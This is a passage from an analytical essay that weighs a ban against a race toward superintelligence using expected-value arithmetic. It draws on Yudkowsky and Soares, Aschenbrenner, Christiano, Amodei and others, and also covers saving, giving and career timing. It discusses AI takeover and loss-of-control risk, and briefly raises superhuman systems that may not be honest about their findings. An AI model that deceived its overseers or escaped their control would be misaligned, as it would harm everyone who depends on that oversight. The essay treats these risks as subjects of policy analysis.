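The case for the race needs one more outcome. Suppose superintelligence is worth +100 under a democracy's control and −50 under a dictatorship's, but in 20% of arrivals it escapes everyone's control and is worth −100. Racing raises the chance that the democracy comes first from 30% to 80%, and again lowers the total value by 5. When somebody controls the superintelligence, a democratic win is worth 150 more than a dictatorship's. Racing is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 150 − 5 = +43. The first three factors are, in order, the chance of arrival, the increase in the democracy's chance of winning, and the share of arrivals under control.

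| Premise changed | Value of the ban | Value of the race |
|---|---|---|
| None | +31 | +43 |
| Arrival has a 20% chance instead of 80% | +4 | +7 |
| Each side adopts the other's chance of catastrophe | −29 | −2 |
| Rivals defy the ban, which lowers arrival only from 80% to 76%; or rivals are so far behind that racing raises the odds of winning only from 75% to 80% | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Secret laboratories need few chips, so the ban lowers arrival only to 75%; or spies copy every American model, so racing does not change the odds of winning | −0.5 | −5 |
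| The policy has a cost of 50 instead of 5 | −14 | −2 |

Both policies are still worthwhile if the chance that superintelligent AI arrives falls to a quarter of its original value, but each stops being worthwhile if its supporters adopt the other side's estimate of catastrophe. Rivals affect the calculation only through how much a policy can change. That effect alone can reverse the advice, even when everyone agrees about superintelligent AI.

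### The conditional behind the ban

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a conditional. *Book Review*, a review on LessWrong, spells it out as the claim that everyone dies if somebody builds superintelligence with methods, and in circumstances, much like today's. The reviewer agrees after adding "probably" before "dies". Whether the claim is true does not depend on whether anyone ever builds superintelligence.

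Yudkowsky and Soares do not give a date either. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they consider it an "easy call" that a technology is coming but hard to predict when. Their example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready in six years.

A more confident forecast of arrival strengthens the case for the ban only if catastrophe is likely enough given arrival. If only 20% of arrivals end in catastrophe, the average arrival is worth +60, and the ban is worth −29 when arrival has an 80% chance. Raising that chance to 100% lowers the ban's value to −35, because the ban then prevents more arrivals that are good on average.

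A consequentialist could support a ban without accepting that everyone would die. If someone values a catastrophe at −1,000 and expects only 20% of arrivals to go badly, the average arrival is worth 80 − 200 = −120 and the ban is worth +43. The disagreement can also run the other way, as Bostrom's reply to the book showed. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on the near-certainty of death to explain why rival governments would sign.

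### What a lower forecast does to the ban

The forecast still matters to whether a ban is worthwhile. Even if superintelligence were certain to kill everyone if it arrived, a ban that halved the chance of arrival but caused a loss of 5 would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 10% without the ban. Below 10%, the ban would mostly stop research that would never have produced superintelligence.

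A ban would probably also give up more if superintelligence isn't coming, since people would lose decades of better medicines and software. If superintelligence is coming soon and will kill everyone, they would lose only the few years of these benefits they would have had before then.

How urgent a ban is depends on when superintelligent AI might arrive, as well as on whether it will. Suppose a government could impose the same ban now or in five years. Waiting avoids five years of losses from the ban, about 0.8. If the chance of arrival in those five years is 40%, and a ban would have halved it, waiting loses 0.2 × 90 = 18. If the chance is only 1%, waiting loses 0.005 × 90 = 0.45, which is less than 0.8, so the government should wait.

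But this assumes that a later ban would work just as well, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. They argue that as researchers improve their algorithms, a dangerous AI will need fewer chips, and inspectors will find it harder to locate them all. Suppose a ban in five years would remove only 40% of the later risk, instead of half. If the other 79 points of the 80% chance come after those five years, waiting loses another 0.079 × 90, or about 7. The government should then act now even though superintelligence is almost certainly more than five years away. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore call for urgent action without a dated forecast, but only because they also claim that enforcement gets harder over time.

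Governments also have less drastic ways to deal with that problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that states that are not yet convinced could start tracking AI chips internationally, and their draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, acknowledges that states may prefer smaller steps before they shut down research. Someone who assigns a low probability to the arrival of superintelligence could support chip tracking and oppose the ban.

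### The race as a comparison between builders

Aschenbrenner's argument for a race depends on superintelligence being better in American hands than in Chinese ones, but not on its arrival being good. If a dictatorship would otherwise build it and use it to enforce its rule forever, a democracy could have reason to build it first, even if it would prefer that nobody built it.

This comparison matters only if somebody controls the superintelligence. The formula for the race multiplies the entire benefit of winning by the share of arrivals under control. If that share is 80%, winning instead of losing is worth 120 on average. If it is 5%, winning is worth 7.5, and if nobody could control a superintelligence, winning would be worth nothing, because people would die whichever country built it.

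Aschenbrenner thinks the danger is lower, though he does not dismiss it. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, he calls controlling AI much smarter than humans an unsolved but solvable problem. Developers mostly teach today's models to behave by having people rate their answers. If a superhuman model wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, a human rater could not tell whether the code contained a security hole. He proposes using several partial methods to align somewhat superhuman systems, then having those systems do the research needed to align their successors. He admits that people may not be able to tell whether such systems are honest about their findings, and that the whole transition could take less than a year.

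Racing could also make control harder. In the example, suppose the chance of losing control stays at 20% if we hold back, but racing raises it for whoever builds. Racing is then worse than holding back if it raises that chance above about 52%. A person could therefore accept everything Aschenbrenner says about China and still reject the race, if they thought racing would raise the risk that much.

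His answer is that a large lead allows the winner to be careful. A two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, he says, while a two-year lead would give the United States time to delay when necessary, and then to offer China a deal once it was clear who would win. On this view, part of the reason to race is to be able to slow down later.

The lead would have to be long enough, and the winner would have to use it. Amodei said in late 2026 that leading American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He gives this as the main reason to seek a deal with China before anyone has won (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If Lifland is right, even a two-year lead would be too short.

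### What rivals would do

More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. People often call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios did in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

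Whether it is one depends on how dangerous the competitors think racing is. Suppose two laboratories each value winning at +100, an even chance of winning at +50, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −100. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both slow down, 30% if one races and 40% if both race. A laboratory that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. The table gives the value of each choice to one laboratory, first with these chances and then with a 95% chance of catastrophe if either laboratory races.

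| The laboratory's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate danger: slow down | +35 | −30 |
| Moderate danger: race | +40 | −10 |
| Extreme danger: slow down | +35 | −95 |
| Extreme danger: race | −90 | −92.5 |

If the danger is moderate, a laboratory does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that both slowed down. A treaty would therefore need penalties to hold. If the danger is extreme, a laboratory that trusts its rival to slow down does better by slowing down too, so the two mostly need reassurance that the other will do so. In this example, racing while the rival slows down stops being attractive once it carries a risk of about a third, well below 95%.

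Yudkowsky and Soares use this reasoning in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* They concede that a country might break the treaty if AI had a 95% chance of bringing its creator great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they think the real odds are nothing like that. For leaders who still do not understand this, they propose deterrence, including military force. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that a lag of months could become permanent. His pessimism is reasonable if the danger is moderate, as he assumes.

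The five premises are therefore not independent. Whether a government races depends partly on how likely its leaders think catastrophe is, not on how likely it actually is. If the arrival of superintelligent AI is nearly always fatal but leaders put the risk at 5%, a ban is badly needed but unlikely to work. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that leaders may not come to believe them.

The AI Futures Project proposes a policy that depends on how China responds. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the group's call to delay superintelligence to 2040. As Lifland describes the plan, American developers would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and the government would try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The developers would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Someone could share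 Aschenbrenner's forecast and his view of the stakes and still prefer this plan if they thought there was a fair chance China would agree.

### Christiano's pause for security

In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave an even shorter timeline than Aschenbrenner's. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human ratings and had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI powerful enough to overthrow a government, and he sees about a one-in-three chance of it within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than 1%.

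It would be a mistake to divide 10% by one third and conclude that 30% of arrivals lead to a takeover, because the one-in-three figure is conditional on nobody slowing down, while the 10% includes the possibility that somebody does. Christiano thinks the takeover risk is significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the message as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

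Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and research secrets. He argues that a laboratory might later see its systems going wrong and want to slow down, but would not dare to if China had already stolen its weights and secrets. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to take most of their algorithmic work. He thinks fixing this would take at least months, possibly six to twelve.

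Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives before the laboratories would otherwise have secured their models against theft. In half of those arrivals, the developers see serious trouble coming, and in half of those cases slowing down would avert a catastrophe, provided that no rival has the models. If the pause raises the chance of keeping the models secure from 20% to 80%, it prevents a catastrophe in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 15% of these arrivals, which lowers the overall risk by 5 percentage points. If spies would steal the models anyway, the pause lowers the risk only through whatever the delay itself achieves.

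The date matters more to Christiano's case for a pause than to the case for a ban. His case depends on superintelligence being about a year away and the security work also taking about a year. If superintelligence were 15 years away, the laboratories could do that work without pausing.

Christiano's position also depends on a view of rivals that he shares with Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that China would find it trivial to infiltrate American laboratories. Both men want better security so that the leader can slow down later, but Christiano would stop improving the algorithms in the meantime, while Aschenbrenner rejects a simple pause. Christiano admits that few people share his view. Even those who take the prospect seriously disagree about timing. The researcher Ege Erdil, for example, argues in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that it is too early to pause.

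### Six weeks that may delay danger by two or three days

Two weeks after that interview, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

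Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how people build it, so he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him describing six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

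Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though six weeks may be a lot in a commercial race. Most progress continues because Anthropic's other research goes on while pretraining is delayed. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both waits in the AI Futures Project's model. The waits have a larger effect than the pretraining delay because they apply to every new model. Their effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which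 is only slightly worse.

We can use Fay and Gil's estimates from the discussion of Bostrom to see what these delays could be worth. They put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and estimate that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Fall in a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | about 0.01 points |
| 14-day wait after each model | 37 days | 0.2 points |
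| 60-day wait after each model | 126 days | 0.7 points |
| A full year's delay | 365 days | 2 points |

So someone can believe there is a one-in-five chance of everyone dying, respond in a way that looks commercially dramatic, and lower the chance by about one in 7,000. This is consistent, as it was for Good to expect a takeover and recommend nothing. A small reduction can still be worth making, since one chance in 7,000 of saving eight billion people amounts to more than a million lives on average. But any benefits of superintelligence would also come two or three days later, and a consequentialist has to compare the delay with what else Anthropic could have done.

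Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. Häggström wants the car to stop. Stopping is right if the road ends at the cliff and the driver will learn nothing on the way. If the fog might clear in the extra time, slowing down has some value, though slowing only to 85 may not help much.

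### What else the delay might buy

Amodei said the purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and a count of days measures neither. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to alignment and related projects. If their work lowered the risk from 20% to 19.5%, it would do about 35 times as much good as the two or three days. The benefit would be in the arrival term, as with other safety research. But nobody has published an estimate of that benefit, and part of it might have been possible without the delay.

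Some readers doubted there was much of a delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training a model and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the public promise were false.

Amodei also hopes to influence other companies. He writes that job candidates who chose Anthropic for its responsible practices have told this to the companies they turned down, which then became more interested in the same practices. If there is a 1% chance that Anthropic's example slows the whole industry by a year, the expected slowdown is 3.65 days, which is more than the direct effect of the delay. At 10%, it is over a month.

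A leading company's example can also do harm. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that by staying in front, Anthropic encourages others to adopt its safety practices but also to race to superintelligence. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. A company that slowed down alone might set a better example but lose its place at the front, where Amodei thinks examples have the most influence.

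A commenter on the LessWrong post gives the usual defence of staying in the race, which is that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60% chance when someone else does. This is Aschenbrenner's comparison applied to companies instead of countries, and it has the same weakness, because it makes no difference which company comes first if nobody can control the result.

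## Saving, careers and giving: decisions where a forecast seems to be enough

Ana and Ben both think superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving, but Ana wants to ban it and Ben wants to speed it up, because they disagree about what would follow. They may still agree that there is little point in saving for retirement, Ana because she doesn't expect to live that long and Ben because he expects to be so rich that his savings won't matter. So the 80% forecast seems to be enough to decide whether to save, whatever they think about the chance of catastrophe.

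### Why riches and extinction both favour saving less

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in January 2023 about "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. With the risk of death written separately, it is

r = δ + m + σg

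Here r is the interest rate at which people are content to save neither more nor less. δ is their impatience, or how much less they care about welfare for each year they have to wait for it. m is their yearly risk of death, and g is the yearly growth of their consumption. σ is their aversion to unequal consumption between years, which is the coefficient of relative risk aversion from Jones's model and equals 1 on the logarithmic curve.

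If impatience and ordinary mortality add up to 1%, σ is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the interest rate is 3%. If AI raises growth to 30%, the interest rate is 31%. For someone who will consume 30% more next year, an extra dollar next year adds only about 77% as much welfare as an extra dollar now, so they need roughly 30% interest to make up for the difference.

If growth stays at 2% but there is also a 10% yearly risk that AI kills everyone, the rate rises from 3% to about 13%. Adding the terms up works only for small risks. Chow and his co-authors also give a more extreme example, in which someone expects a 50% chance of extinction next year and otherwise the same income as now. If they can borrow $10 at no interest, they expect to repay only $5 on average, and borrowing stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%.

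If enough people reasoned this way, savings would become scarce and long-term interest rates would rise. The table gives the rise in the 30-year real rate in Chow and colleagues' model. They assumed that transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30%.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
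| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The chance of extinction has little effect on the interest rate in this model. With a 45% chance of arrival by 2043, raising the chance that AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

### What interest rates have done

Chow and his co-authors also used the formula in reverse to work out what investors expected. At the end of 2022 the American 30-year real rate was 1.6%, and no real rate in their data had exceeded 5%. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the bond market was badly wrong.

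The evidence for the link with growth is fairly good. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used inflation-linked bonds and inflation forecasts for 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates. There is much less evidence on extinction, because nobody can measure how that risk has changed over time. Their forum post relies instead on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

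Real rates have risen considerably since 2022. In a March 2026 interview, Basil Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75%, which he called the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms, and far too low for a market that expected 30% growth soon (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). In August the Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973% (TIPSwatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). By November long-term real yields were at their highest in more than two decades (EconoTimes, *Brooks Warns Rising U.S. Real Yields Could Push Economy Toward Recession*, 2026).

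The 1.4-point rise roughly matches the model's result for a one-in-four chance of transformative AI by 2043, but AI may not be the cause. The natural rate, which is the real rate that would hold once temporary disturbances have passed, has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) found that it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI news.

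In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025 and found the same pattern. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. According to the interest-rate formula, this would mean that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth, or a smaller chance of extinction or unlimited abundance. That would be an odd reaction, and Andrews and Farboodi consider several other explanations. One is that AI makes the owners of risky assets richer, while people who rely on safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more.

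People also disagree about why the overall level of yields has risen. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the rise to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. Corporate borrowing to build datacentres pushes rates up even if savers expect neither to become rich nor to die. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits and points out that a sharp fall in AI shares in early November had essentially no effect on long yields.

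So the interest rate is a poor guide to what investors believe about AI. That doesn't refute the advice to save less, because someone confident that AI will bring riches or extinction can follow it whatever bond investors believe.

### Why this is only a partial exception

Ana is deciding whether to put an extra $100 into a pension that pays 3% real interest. The $100 would grow to $181 in 20 years. She consumes $50,000 a year now and expects to consume $40,000 in retirement if superintelligence never comes. On the logarithmic curve, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to how much a person already consumes, so the $181 would be worth as much to her as 181 × 50/40 = $226 spent today. The table shows the same calculation for four ways in which superintelligence could arrive, ignoring impatience. In the last row, she puts the money into shares that rise fiftyfold.

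| Future in 20 years | Her yearly consumption | What the $100 becomes | Worth in spending today |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | $40,000 | $181 | $226 |
| Riches for everyone | $1,000,000 | $181 | $9 |
| Extinction | none | nothing | $0 |
| Wages disappear and little help comes | $10,000 | $181 | $903 |
| Shares boom | $500,000 | $5,000 | $500 |

If superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving and always brings riches, saving the $100 is worth 0.2 × 226 + 0.8 × 9 = $52. If it always brings extinction, saving is worth $45. Both are less than $100, so Ana should spend the money, and so should Ben if his finances are like hers. The threshold probability, above which spending is better, is 58% if superintelligence brings riches and 56% if it brings extinction. Someone whose estimate is above 58% doesn't need to know which of the two to expect. (This isn't quite dominance, since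 saving is still better if superintelligence never comes.)

But this works only because two premises about outcomes happen to support the same decision. Ana would have little use for the money if she were rich, and none if she were dead. Chow and colleagues' 2023 paper builds these outcomes into its definitions. It defines "aligned" transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and "unaligned" transformative AI as technology that causes human extinction. A forecast of transformative AI in this sense is therefore also a forecast of what it would do, unlike a forecast merely that AI will far exceed the best humans.

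Even a small chance that superintelligent AI leaves Ana poor can change whether she should save. Suppose her probability of arrival is still 80%, but 10% of arrivals leave her without wages and without much help, and the other 90% make her rich. Saving the $100 is then worth 0.2 × 226 + 0.8 × (0.1 × 903 + 0.9 × 9) = $124, so she should save it. The advice changes from spending to saving once the bad outcomes make up about 7% of arrivals.

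### Futures in which savers do better

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh show that automation can change wages dramatically before machines can do every task. In their model, wages first rise and then fall as automation spreads. Someone who loses their job during this transition may need savings to live on until the benefits of automation reach them, if they ever do.

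Caleb Maresca built this worry into a model of interest rates. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* explains that the rate falls because workers who depend on their wages and can't invest in risky assets save desperately, expecting to lose those wages.

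Chow and his co-authors anticipated part of this objection and replied that asset prices mostly reflect the wishes of the wealthy, so rates would rise even if only a minority expected to become extremely rich. They also doubted that an economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. The first reply concerns the market rate and doesn't help a clerk who expects to be left out. If rich people's spending plans push interest rates up, the clerk has even more reason to save.

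Wealth could also determine who gets the benefits of AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI takes over all human work and that each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when AI arrives. If shares are proportional to wealth, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more. Households therefore compete to save beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Saving more is prudent for each household, but when they all do it, none gains a larger share and all have consumed less. Interest rates also rise in Chow and colleagues' model, but there people save less.

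High returns can have a similar effect. On the logarithmic curve, and ignoring impatience, saving is better than spending whenever the investment grows by a larger factor than the saver's consumption. In the last row of the table, Ana becomes ten times richer, but her shares rise fiftyfold, so she should have bought more of them. The case for saving less is strongest for money lent at a low fixed rate.

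Finally, Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), points out that growth improves goods as well as making more of them, so a future dollar could bring more welfare than a present one. For example, if superintelligence led to a $200,000 treatment that added centuries to a person's life, few people would regret having saved for it.

### Giving now or later

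A prudent choice for Ana as a saver may not be the right one for her as a consequentialist donor. The richer she is in the future, the less a dollar she saves will be worth to her, but the value of a dollar she gives away depends on how rich the recipients will be and what the money can still change.

The case for giving now is easiest to make for AI safety work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years, and that money for safety research is useless afterwards because the outcome is settled. A donor who invests $100 at 3% will have $134 after ten years, but only a 50% chance of being able to use it, so waiting is worth $67 on average. Giving now is better unless the projects available in ten years would do about one and a half times as much good per dollar. This argument relies on the money having no use once superintelligence exists and, as with Ana's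 pension, it applies whether the arrival would be good or bad.

That premise is less plausible for someone who gives to poor families. If superintelligence makes everyone rich, those families won't need a later gift. If it wipes out wages in poor countries and the profits stay elsewhere, a later gift could do far more good than one today.

Chow and his co-authors contrast their advice with the economist Philip Trammell's case for "patient philanthropy". When interest rates are positive, a donor who gives the distant future as much weight as the present can do more good by investing for a long time before giving. At 3%, $100 becomes about $1,900 in a century. If each year brings a 1% chance of a catastrophe that makes the money useless, the investment is worth about $700 on average, and if the chance is 5%, about $11. Fay, who counts every future life equally, could therefore choose to invest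 first or to give now, depending on how high she thinks that yearly chance is.

Chow and his co-authors suggest that people who expect transformative AI sooner than the market does could borrow now to fund work such as AI safety. In their example with a 50% chance of extinction, the borrower expects to repay only half of a $10 loan. That benefits the borrower, but a consequentialist has to count the lender too. The loan moves $10 from whatever the lender would have done with it to safety work, and the world gains only if the safety work is the better use. The chance of never having to repay doesn't make the research any more effective.

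They also suggest betting that interest rates will rise. A bond fund with an average term (duration) of 20 years loses about 20% of its value for each percentage point that rates rise, so someone who bet against such a fund at the end of 2022 has probably done well, though perhaps for reasons that had little to do with AI. The bet also pays off only if investors change their minds while people can still spend the winnings. A donor who wants money for an emergency shortly before superintelligence arrives might accept that risk, but a saver who expects to be rich or dead soon afterwards has less reason to.

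### When the important decisions happen

Careers raise a similar problem, because training takes years and superintelligence might arrive before the benefits make up for the time spent. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 newsletter post, describes someone who wants to influence AI policy and is considering a two-year master's degree from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year from 2029 through 2036 and make no difference after that.

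A simple method is to pick one date. If AI transforms the world at the end of 2033, starting work at once gives seven years of impact. Taking the degree first gives five years at 1.4 times the impact, which is also seven, so the options are tied. The post credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the point that people should use a distribution of dates instead. With the author's figures, using a distribution slightly favours the degree.

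The post then questions whether to use arrival dates at all. Some decisions that shape how AI turns out have probably been made already, others will come around the time AI becomes dangerous, and others only after people have survived that period. For example, the author reads the forecasts of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, as giving a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. But Greenblatt assigns only 15% of the importance of decisions to the years before 2029, with 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later.

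With these weights, someone who skips the degree scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 up to the end of 2036. Someone who takes it misses the first 15 points and scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. The 40 points after 2036 are the same either way.

The last step is to adjust for leverage, or how much one person's work can change a decision. Greenblatt argues that leverage is higher if powerful AI comes soon, because fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, and because it is easier to plan when one can guess which companies, techniques and politicians will matter. Greenblatt therefore multiplies the weight before 2029 by three and the weight after 2036 by one third. After rescaling to 100%, the four periods have weights of about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. Greenblatt calls this the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

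| Method | What it needs besides forecast dates | Score without the degree | Score with the degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One date, end of 2033 | How much the degree helps | 7 | 7 |
| Decision importance | Also when the important decisions happen | 60 | 63 |
| Importance adjusted for leverage | Also how much one person can change in each period | 87 | 61 |

The degree now looks like a clear mistake, but this depends almost entirely on the multiplier of three. Skipping the degree is better only if work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in 2029–2036. The author admits that the multipliers could be totally wrong, since they come from answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey. Leverage may also vary between people, and a junior employee whom nobody listens to in 2027 might have less than average, so the degree could be worth taking for them.

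Ana and Ben could use the same distribution, both decide to skip the degree, and then spend 2027 lobbying against each other. The method helps them decide when to be in a job, but what to do there still depends on whether they think superintelligence would be good or bad.

### Planning for early and late arrival together

The case for "broad timelines" is that well-informed forecasters give median dates decades apart, and many are very unsure of their own estimates, so planning for a narrow range of years would be overconfident. Uncertainty also doesn't justify choosing the most convenient date in the range, or waiting until the date is clear, since by then it may be too late to do much.

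This makes long projects look better than they do to someone who plans around a single early date. Suppose a six-year doctorate would do twice as much good as the best quick project, but only if it is finished before superintelligence arrives. Someone who plans on arrival in five years would give the doctorate no value. But if the chance of arrival within six years is 30%, the doctorate is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and the quick project is worth 1. Leverage can change the answer here too. If the quick project does three times as much good when superintelligence arrives within six years, it is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 and beats the doctorate.

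Supporters of broad timelines accept that early arrival deserves extra weight, because people are least prepared for it. But they think people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that need five years or more, such as building a research field or rising through a government department. They also recommend plans that don't rely on today's politicians, companies and techniques, which may all have changed if superintelligence arrives late. Multiplier suggests that the field's present division of effort may be about right. It adds that the policy degree is fairly flexible, because it is still useful if AI comes later than expected, while researchers preparing for a distant arrival have to guess what AI will look like by then.

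A community can prepare for several dates more easily than one person can. To divide the work, it needs estimates of how much each project would achieve if superintelligence came early or late, and how much less each additional person would contribute. An individual also has to know what the others are doing. If a hundred people are preparing for 2028 and nobody is preparing for 2040, the next person might do more good by preparing for 2040, even if they think 2028 is more likely.

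## Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2026: different probabilities and much the same advice

People who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive can still give much the same advice. On November 27, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Patel had planned a debate, but the two agreed on much more than he expected.

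### Where the two probabilities come from

Erdil attributes the gap to one idea, the "software-only singularity", which is Good's intelligence explosion with a fixed number of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data. Each generation of AI would use these more efficiently for AI research, which could perhaps fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will probably speed up a lot after that.

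Smith (2026) summarises the mixed evidence in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* The writer Ramez Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive. But the evaluation group METR looked at Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration there. Most of those data are private, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust the guess.

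Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI in a couple of years *unless* the companies slow down substantially. Like Christiano's one in three, this is a forecast of what happens if nobody changes course, so advice could still affect the outcome.

### What they agree on and where they part

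Both men think the difference between 20% and 50% is not huge. They say either figure makes the situation crazy enough that society needs a sensible plan. They also agree that if superintelligence will need some kind of global treaty to go well, America should stop antagonising China.

Kokotajlo's group has presented its plan, the joint slowdown that Lifland described, as a story called *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story is deliberately a bit optimistic because it assumes that the government does what the group recommends. He defends the format because many ambitious plans turn out not to work when someone goes through them step by step.

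Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, while Lifland, writing for Kokotajlo's group, wants a pause as soon as possible. Erdil's reason is presumably the one in the subtitle Patel gave the episode, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake". They also disagree about how AI systems would treat people if they far outnumbered and outthought us, and about how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice.

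### Why 20% and 50% can support the same act

The threshold probability, above which an act is worth doing, explains much of this pattern. If an act gains G when superintelligence comes and loses L when it does not, its expected value is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

p > L/(G + L)

This threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G, so doubling both leaves it where it was.

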